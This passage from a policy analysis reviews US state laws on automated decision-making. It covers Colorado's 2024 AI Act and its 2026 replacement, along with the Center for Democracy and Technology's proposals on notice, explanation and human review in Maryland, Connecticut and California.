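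The claim that the Act would drive business away is weaker, because the Act applied to companies doing business in Colorado wherever they were based. A lender that moved to Texas and kept lending to Coloradans would have had the same duties. Still, a startup choosing its first market might have avoided the state. Bryan Leach, chief executive of the digital coupon company Ibotta, said that even an amended version would "exacerbate the damage" to Colorado's reputation, according to MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025). Weiser shared the concern about a competitive disadvantage.

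### A year of failed amendments

About a week before the 2025 session ended, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, introduced a bill to narrow it. As MultiState described it, SB 25-318 would have dropped the duty of care and at first exempted companies with up to 500 employees from assessments. Rejected job applicants would have lost their right to appeal. But the bill would also have broadened the assessments to cover accessibility, labor law, privacy and validity, which were some of the changes CDT's coalition wanted.

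It also limited the law to decisions in which AI was the "principal basis". This would have brought back the problem CDT saw in New York. Scherer complained that "industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted", but conceded that "this might be the best we can get right now".

Industry opposed the bill anyway. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists witnesses from the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opposed, others as seeking amendments, the state AFL-CIO as neutral, and nobody as in favor. Rodriguez himself moved to shelve the bill, and the committee agreed, five to two.

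Polis called a special session in August for lawmakers to reduce the Act's "fiscal and negative economic impact", as quoted in IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026). CDT and more than 50 other groups backed a replacement called the AI Sunshine Act, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* (2025). They warned that further delay would leave people unprotected and reward corporate "intransigence". Lawmakers could not agree on the substance, so the AI Sunshine Act ended up doing little except moving the original Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

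### The lawsuit and the 2026 law

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Act, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily barred it (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

By then, a working group that Polis had convened on the Chamber of Commerce's recommendation had drafted a replacement. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) noted that the group's meetings were not fully public. Adam Fox, a consumer health advocate in the group, defended the result as a compromise with concessions on all sides. Rodriguez carried the bill through the Senate but was unhappy with it. He said it had "no testing, no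 requirements" and that people would only be told that an automated system had made a decision. He shortened the period for curing violations from 90 days in the draft to 60.

Polis signed the bill on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) differs from the earlier Act as follows:

| Subject | 2024 Act, which never took effect | 2026 law, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
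| Scope | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one | ADMT used to "materially influence" one |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice | Direct to the person where possible, with the system's purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Principal reasons, the system's part, data types and sources | The decision and the system's part within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
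| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Cure | A defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure possible; ends in 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |

The criteria Scherer gave the task force in October 2024 are one way to judge the new law, though this comparison is not CDT's own.

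The law's scope held up best. Ranking, scoring or recommending people counts as material influence unless the use is trivial, so the law should cover a program that screens out 800 applicants. The law excludes spell-checkers and similar tools. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to "summarize, organize" or present information for human review, and an employer could try to describe résumé screening that way.

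Coverage also varies by industry. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), banks and credit unions lost the exemption they had under the 2024 Act. Coverage of health care narrowed. Most of the law does not apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy statute, except in employment decisions, and it treats insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as already compliant. Mass denials of the kind reported at Cigna, one of Scherer's examples to the task force, would probably not trigger the law's ordinary notices.

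The new notices and explanations fall well short of what Scherer wanted. A rejected tenant could learn the name of the screening program, its role in the decision and the source of its data without learning why she was rejected. The 2024 Act would have entitled her to the principal reasons.

The right to human review is more carefully drafted than before. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. But the right applies only if a rejected person asks for a review, so the recruiter can still reject all 800 applicants without reading their résumés.

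The replacement drops the presumption and the affirmative defense, along with the duty of care they qualified. Complying with the new law is no defense under any other law, a rule CDT had proposed in Connecticut. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's unlawful discrimination, so a vendor cannot pass that liability to an employer.

By CDT's standards, the law looks weakest on enforcement. It gives no one a new right to sue, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one employee. The 2025 brief had called for either allowing private lawsuits or giving the attorney general proper resources.

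xAI's suit could still affect the timetable. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggested that some or all of the claims might be moot, since the new law removed many of the provisions that xAI had attacked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the challenge might delay the January start.

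The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Before adopting them, the attorney general must take written comments and hold at least one public hearing. The rules may also clarify "materially influence" with examples and presumptions. If they presumed that any system that ranks or scores applicants meets the test, an employer would find it much harder to decide privately that the law does not apply.

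## Maryland and California: notice, explanation and human review

On March 4, 2025, a Maryland House committee heard HB 1331, a bill that already contained several things CDT had asked Connecticut to add, including direct notice and a chance to correct data. In *Testimony of Matthew Scherer*, Scherer (2025) praised the bill for avoiding many of the loopholes in other states' bills. Most of the changes he requested concerned what companies would have to tell people.

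### A right to appeal without an explanation

The Maryland General Assembly's bill *Consumer Protection* (2025) resembled Colorado's 2024 act. Both included yearly assessments, notices, and rights to correct wrong data and appeal to a human.

Scherer objected that without an explanation, people would "not know whether there is anything to correct or appeal". Suppose a program misreads the dates on a résumé and records a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. She would have no reason to suspect a mistake if the employer said only that the program uses employment history, but she would see the error immediately if told that a two-year gap had lowered her score.

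HB 1331 required companies to disclose "the reason for the decision", but in a standardized disclosure that a company had to make available when it began using the system. Such a document can describe how a program treats applicants in general but not why it rejected a particular one, so Scherer was right that the bill lacked a real right to explanation.

### CDT's wording in Maryland and Connecticut

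Under CDT's proposal, the notice given before a decision would state which characteristics the system measures, how it measures them, why they are relevant to the decision, and what part humans play. It would also link to a public page describing the system's logic, its data sources and the results of the latest impact assessment.

The explanation after the decision would give the principal factors behind it, the sources of the data, and the system's role. It would also tell people what they could have done, if anything, to get a different result. CDT had proposed a similar explanation in Connecticut a year earlier, with some differences:

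| Subject | Connecticut, 2024 | Maryland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the explanation | 14 days | 24 hours |
| Reasons | Principal factors, characteristics and logic | Principal factors and variables, with data sources |
| What could have changed the result | Not listed, though the explanation had to be "actionable" | Required |
| Systems the company cannot explain | Ban on use | Ban on use |
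| Opting out | A right to another process | No request |

CDT gave no reason for the shorter deadline, and its Maryland wording did not say when the 24 hours began. A program can print its main factors immediately, but if a manager weighed the program's score against an interview, the employer would also have to write down the manager's reasons, because the explanation had to cover what led to the decision as a whole. The duty covered favorable decisions too, so an employer would have had to explain its decision to the person it hired.

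In Connecticut, CDT wanted companies to honor any request for an alternative to the automated system and not retaliate against people who asked. It cited the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which supported opting out only "where appropriate", but CDT's text left out that limit. Under CDT's text, an employer with 1,000 résumés would have had to find another way to assess every applicant who asked. In Maryland, CDT relied on the appeal already in the bill, but an appeal comes after the decision, which is late for someone who could not use the test.

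### Why disabled applicants need notice

Federal law generally bars employers from asking about a disability before making a conditional job offer. An applicant who needs an accommodation therefore usually has to request it, and she cannot do that unless she knows what the test involves.

For *Screened Out* (2024), a study CDT published with two partner organizations, Luria, Scherer and colleagues asked 17 disabled people to try the kinds of tests employers use. Eleven had sought or might seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they attempted up to eight simulated tests over two sittings and then gave an hour-long interview. The tests included a personality questionnaire, several games, and a video interview in which software classified facial expressions.

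Nine participants could not complete at least one test because of a disability, and seven others scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. In an arithmetic game, players had to click on bubbles that appeared and disappeared around the screen. Only two of the participants with vision disabilities could finish it, and they scored in the first and third percentiles. Most blind or low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests.

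A shotgun blast had disfigured one participant's face, and they could not really smile or frown. HB 1331 required a "plain language description" of the video interview, which might have said only that AI would assess the answers. CDT's wording would have required the employer to disclose that the software measured facial expressions, in time for the applicant to ask for a human interviewer.

The study cannot show how much notice would help, because all participants knew in advance that software would analyze their faces. It does suggest that notice is not enough. One test platform offered 25 percent more time and the other offered no specific accommodations, so participants who knew about a problem could do little about it. Participants also pointed out that asking for an accommodation reveals a disability, and most of them did not want a test to force them to disclose one.

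The sample was small and included no nondisabled people for comparison. The tests came from test-preparation companies, whose versions may differ from those employers buy. Luria and colleagues do not present the results as typical of disabled workers.

Scherer told the Maryland committee that HB 1331 exempted "artificial intelligence-enabled video games", which could have excluded tests like these. The bill as introduced contained no such exemption, but the phrase appears in *HB 1331 (Qi)* (2025), a letter in which the trade group TechNet asked the committee to add a long list of exclusions.

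### The ban on systems a company cannot explain

CDT's ban would have depended on what counts as an accurate explanation, which neither of its texts defined.

Decisions made by simple scoring programs are easy to explain. If a landlord's program awards points for income, savings and rental history and rejects anyone below 60, a list of the points an applicant lost fully explains the rejection.

A decision is harder to explain when several factors could each have produced it. Suppose a program rejects anyone who has an eviction record or earns less than three times the rent, and it rejects a woman to whom both apply. Removing the eviction or raising her income alone would not change the result. A company that tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although either was enough to reject her. The mistake is easy to spot with two factors, but a model with hundreds of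 inputs can contain many such combinations. The usual methods for estimating each input's influence can also rank the inputs differently for the same person.

CDT's phrase "principal factors" favors a looser standard for accurate explanations, under which it is enough to name inputs that actually affected the result. Many complex scoring models would meet that standard, but almost no neural network would meet one that required reproducing the model's whole calculation in terms an applicant can follow.

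Even on that reading, the ban could bar some products. A vendor whose software labels a candidate "angry" may not know which facial features produced the label. A chatbot that ranks résumés can write a fluent reason for each ranking, but that reason may not be what determined the ranking. The ban makes sense for such products, since a plausible but false explanation could lead an applicant to correct the wrong thing. But each company would judge the accuracy of its own explanations, and applicants could rarely check them.

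### The credit reporting precedent

CDT argued that these duties were not new. Scherer said that banks began using computer-generated credit scores in the 1960s and that unexplained or mistaken refusals outraged consumers. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which he said gave people the right to know the factors in credit decisions and to correct the data behind them.

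This history conflates two laws. The 1970 act required lenders to tell people when a credit report had contributed to a refusal, and it let people learn what was in their files and dispute errors. The duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit came from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The second statute is the better precedent for CDT. Lenders have had to give reasons for decades, even as scoring has grown more complex. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to state the specific reasons for a refusal, which is close to CDT's ban.

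The comparison is weaker outside lending. A credit file consists largely of records, such as a missed payment, that a person can challenge with proof if they are false, but a hiring game's estimate of someone's appetite for risk has no record behind it to correct. Lenders also generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result, compared with the 24 hours in CDT's proposal. The 1970 act already covers background reports that landlords and employers buy from outside agencies, so CDT's proposal would have added the most where companies analyze data they collect themselves.

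Although the credit bureaus have decades of experience with these rules, their trade group, CDIA, registered as opposed to HB 1331, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025).

### Trade secrets and the end of Maryland's bill

HB 1331 let developers withhold trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would create a security risk for them. Scherer asked the committee to delete both exemptions, arguing that they left developers to decide what qualified. He gave the example of Theranos, which had claimed trade secret protection for information showing that its blood tests did not work.

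This was a stricter position than CDT had taken in Connecticut, where it accepted an exemption for trade secrets but objected to a broader one for "confidential or proprietary information". As a fallback in Maryland, it proposed letting companies redact trade secrets if they told readers where and why.

TechNet replied that the disclosure rules conflicted with the exemption. This objection had some merit, because the exemption covered what developers disclosed but not what deployers told consumers. TechNet also warned that detailed disclosures would confuse people. It raised the same concern about foreign adversaries as industry members of Colorado's task force, though that danger seems remote for a plain-language notice to a tenant.

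TechNet asked the committee to delete a passage it described as disclosure requirements, but the lines it listed also contained the rights to correct data and to appeal. It gave no argument against either right. The two sides were closer on redaction than their letters suggest. TechNet's draft would have required a company that withheld information to say so and give its basis, much as CDT's fallback would have.

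Some technology groups opposed the bill, but the Maryland Tech Council's *House Bill 1331* (2025) supported it with amendments, including lighter duties for small companies and enforcement by the attorney general alone. CDT wanted to allow private lawsuits. The Maryland General Assembly recorded no action on the bill after the hearing. Lawmakers did pass HB 956, a bill to create an AI workgroup, which TechNet supported. The governor signed it on April 22, according to *Consumer Protection* (2025), a page from the bill-tracking service Plural.

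### California's definition and AB 2930

CDT urged Maryland to replace its "substantial factor" test with a definition from California's AB 2885, which became law in 2024. That definition covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations people use "to assist or replace" their own judgment. It lacks the word "substantially", which CDT blamed for much of the trouble with New York City's hiring law. But California used the definition for state agencies' own systems, so it had not been tested as a rule for private companies.

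CDT had also tried to strengthen AB 2930, a California bill on private companies. CDT and 14 other groups signed Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an April 3 letter offering to support the bill if its author amended it. The draft required only a vague notice before a decision and no explanation afterward. It let people opt out only when software made the decision alone, so companies could avoid the opt-out by having a person rubber-stamp the software's decision. The coalition asked for a specific, accurate explanation that people could act on, and a stronger right to opt out.

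Several of the coalition's other requests matched CDT's in Connecticut, including independent assessments, an end to the right to cure, and private lawsuits, which an earlier version of the bill had allowed. The coalition also wanted the bill to cover any system that was a "contributing factor" in a decision. It opposed the bill's special protection for trade secrets, arguing that developers could protect themselves through contracts.

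The coalition argued against the right to cure by citing California's privacy law, which had included one. According to the coalition's letter, that law had led to one enforcement action in its first four years. The coalition attributed the delay to the right to cure, though a new law can be slow to produce cases for other reasons.

The groups also wanted to narrow the bill in one respect, by removing decisions about people already in a job. They said that AI at work caused harms beyond discrimination, and that unions and other experts on workers' rights should help write separate rules. Business groups wanted to narrow the bill much further. In a joint letter published by CCIA, they complained that it applied to "every industry imaginable" and was not sufficiently limited to high-risk uses.

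The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, moved toward the coalition's position. By July the bill included rights to opt out and to an explanation of how a company used the tool, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024). Consumer Reports, speaking for itself and not for CDT, dropped its conditions and supported the bill once the bill offered an explanation after the decision and a chance to correct information. On August 31 Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file, as the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2024) records, and it did not become law.

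### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency had separate authority to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Shetty (2022) spoke to the agency for CDT in *Pre-rulemaking Stakeholder Session on Automated Decision-making*, before the agency had proposed any rules. In February 2025, CDT's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) responded to a full draft.

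The draft covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. CDT objected, as it had in Connecticut, that companies would decide for themselves whether they were covered. Its example was an employer that relies heavily on an automated personality test to choose whom to promote but says written reviews count too. CDT recommended the "assist or replace" definition instead.

Consumer Reports complained that the agency's next draft, in May, instead narrowed the scope "much further". California's Office of Administrative Law approved the final rules in September 2025, and their duties on automated decision-making technology apply from January 1, 2027.

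| Subject | CDT's request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that "assist or replace" human judgment | Systems that replace or "substantially replace" it |
| Notice before use | Add the system's risks and any alternatives | Purpose, how the system works, and the alternative for people who opt out |
| After an adverse decision | A notice giving the reasoning behind that decision | No automatic notice |
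| Access on request | Let an agent make the request | The system's logic and the outcome for that person |

Under the final rules, a system does not substantially replace human judgment if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company that meets these criteria does not have to give an ADMT notice. CDT had suggested similar criteria, but it wanted companies to consider them when assessing a system's risks.

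The rules should therefore cover a recruiter who rejects 800 people without opening their résumés. They would not cover CDT's promotion example if a manager actually weighed the test against the written reviews. Careful review protects employees from some of the software's mistakes, but those employees would not learn about the test or be able to tell whether the review was careful.

People covered by the rules can ask how the system reached its output about them. The company normally has 45 days to answer, which it can extend to 90, and it may leave out trade secrets. CDT had wanted companies to explain the reasoning behind an adverse decision without being asked, and to provide statistics that would let people compare their results with other people's.

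The right to opt out has large exceptions. A company can instead offer an appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision. An employer need not offer an opt-out from a hiring system that it uses only to assess ability to do the job, provided the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who cannot smile might therefore have no right under the privacy rules to refuse a video interview that scores facial expressions. The applicant could still request an accommodation under disability law, and should receive a notice before the interview that describes how the system works. CDT's comment did not challenge the draft's exceptions for hiring, though CDT's Connecticut proposal had contained none.
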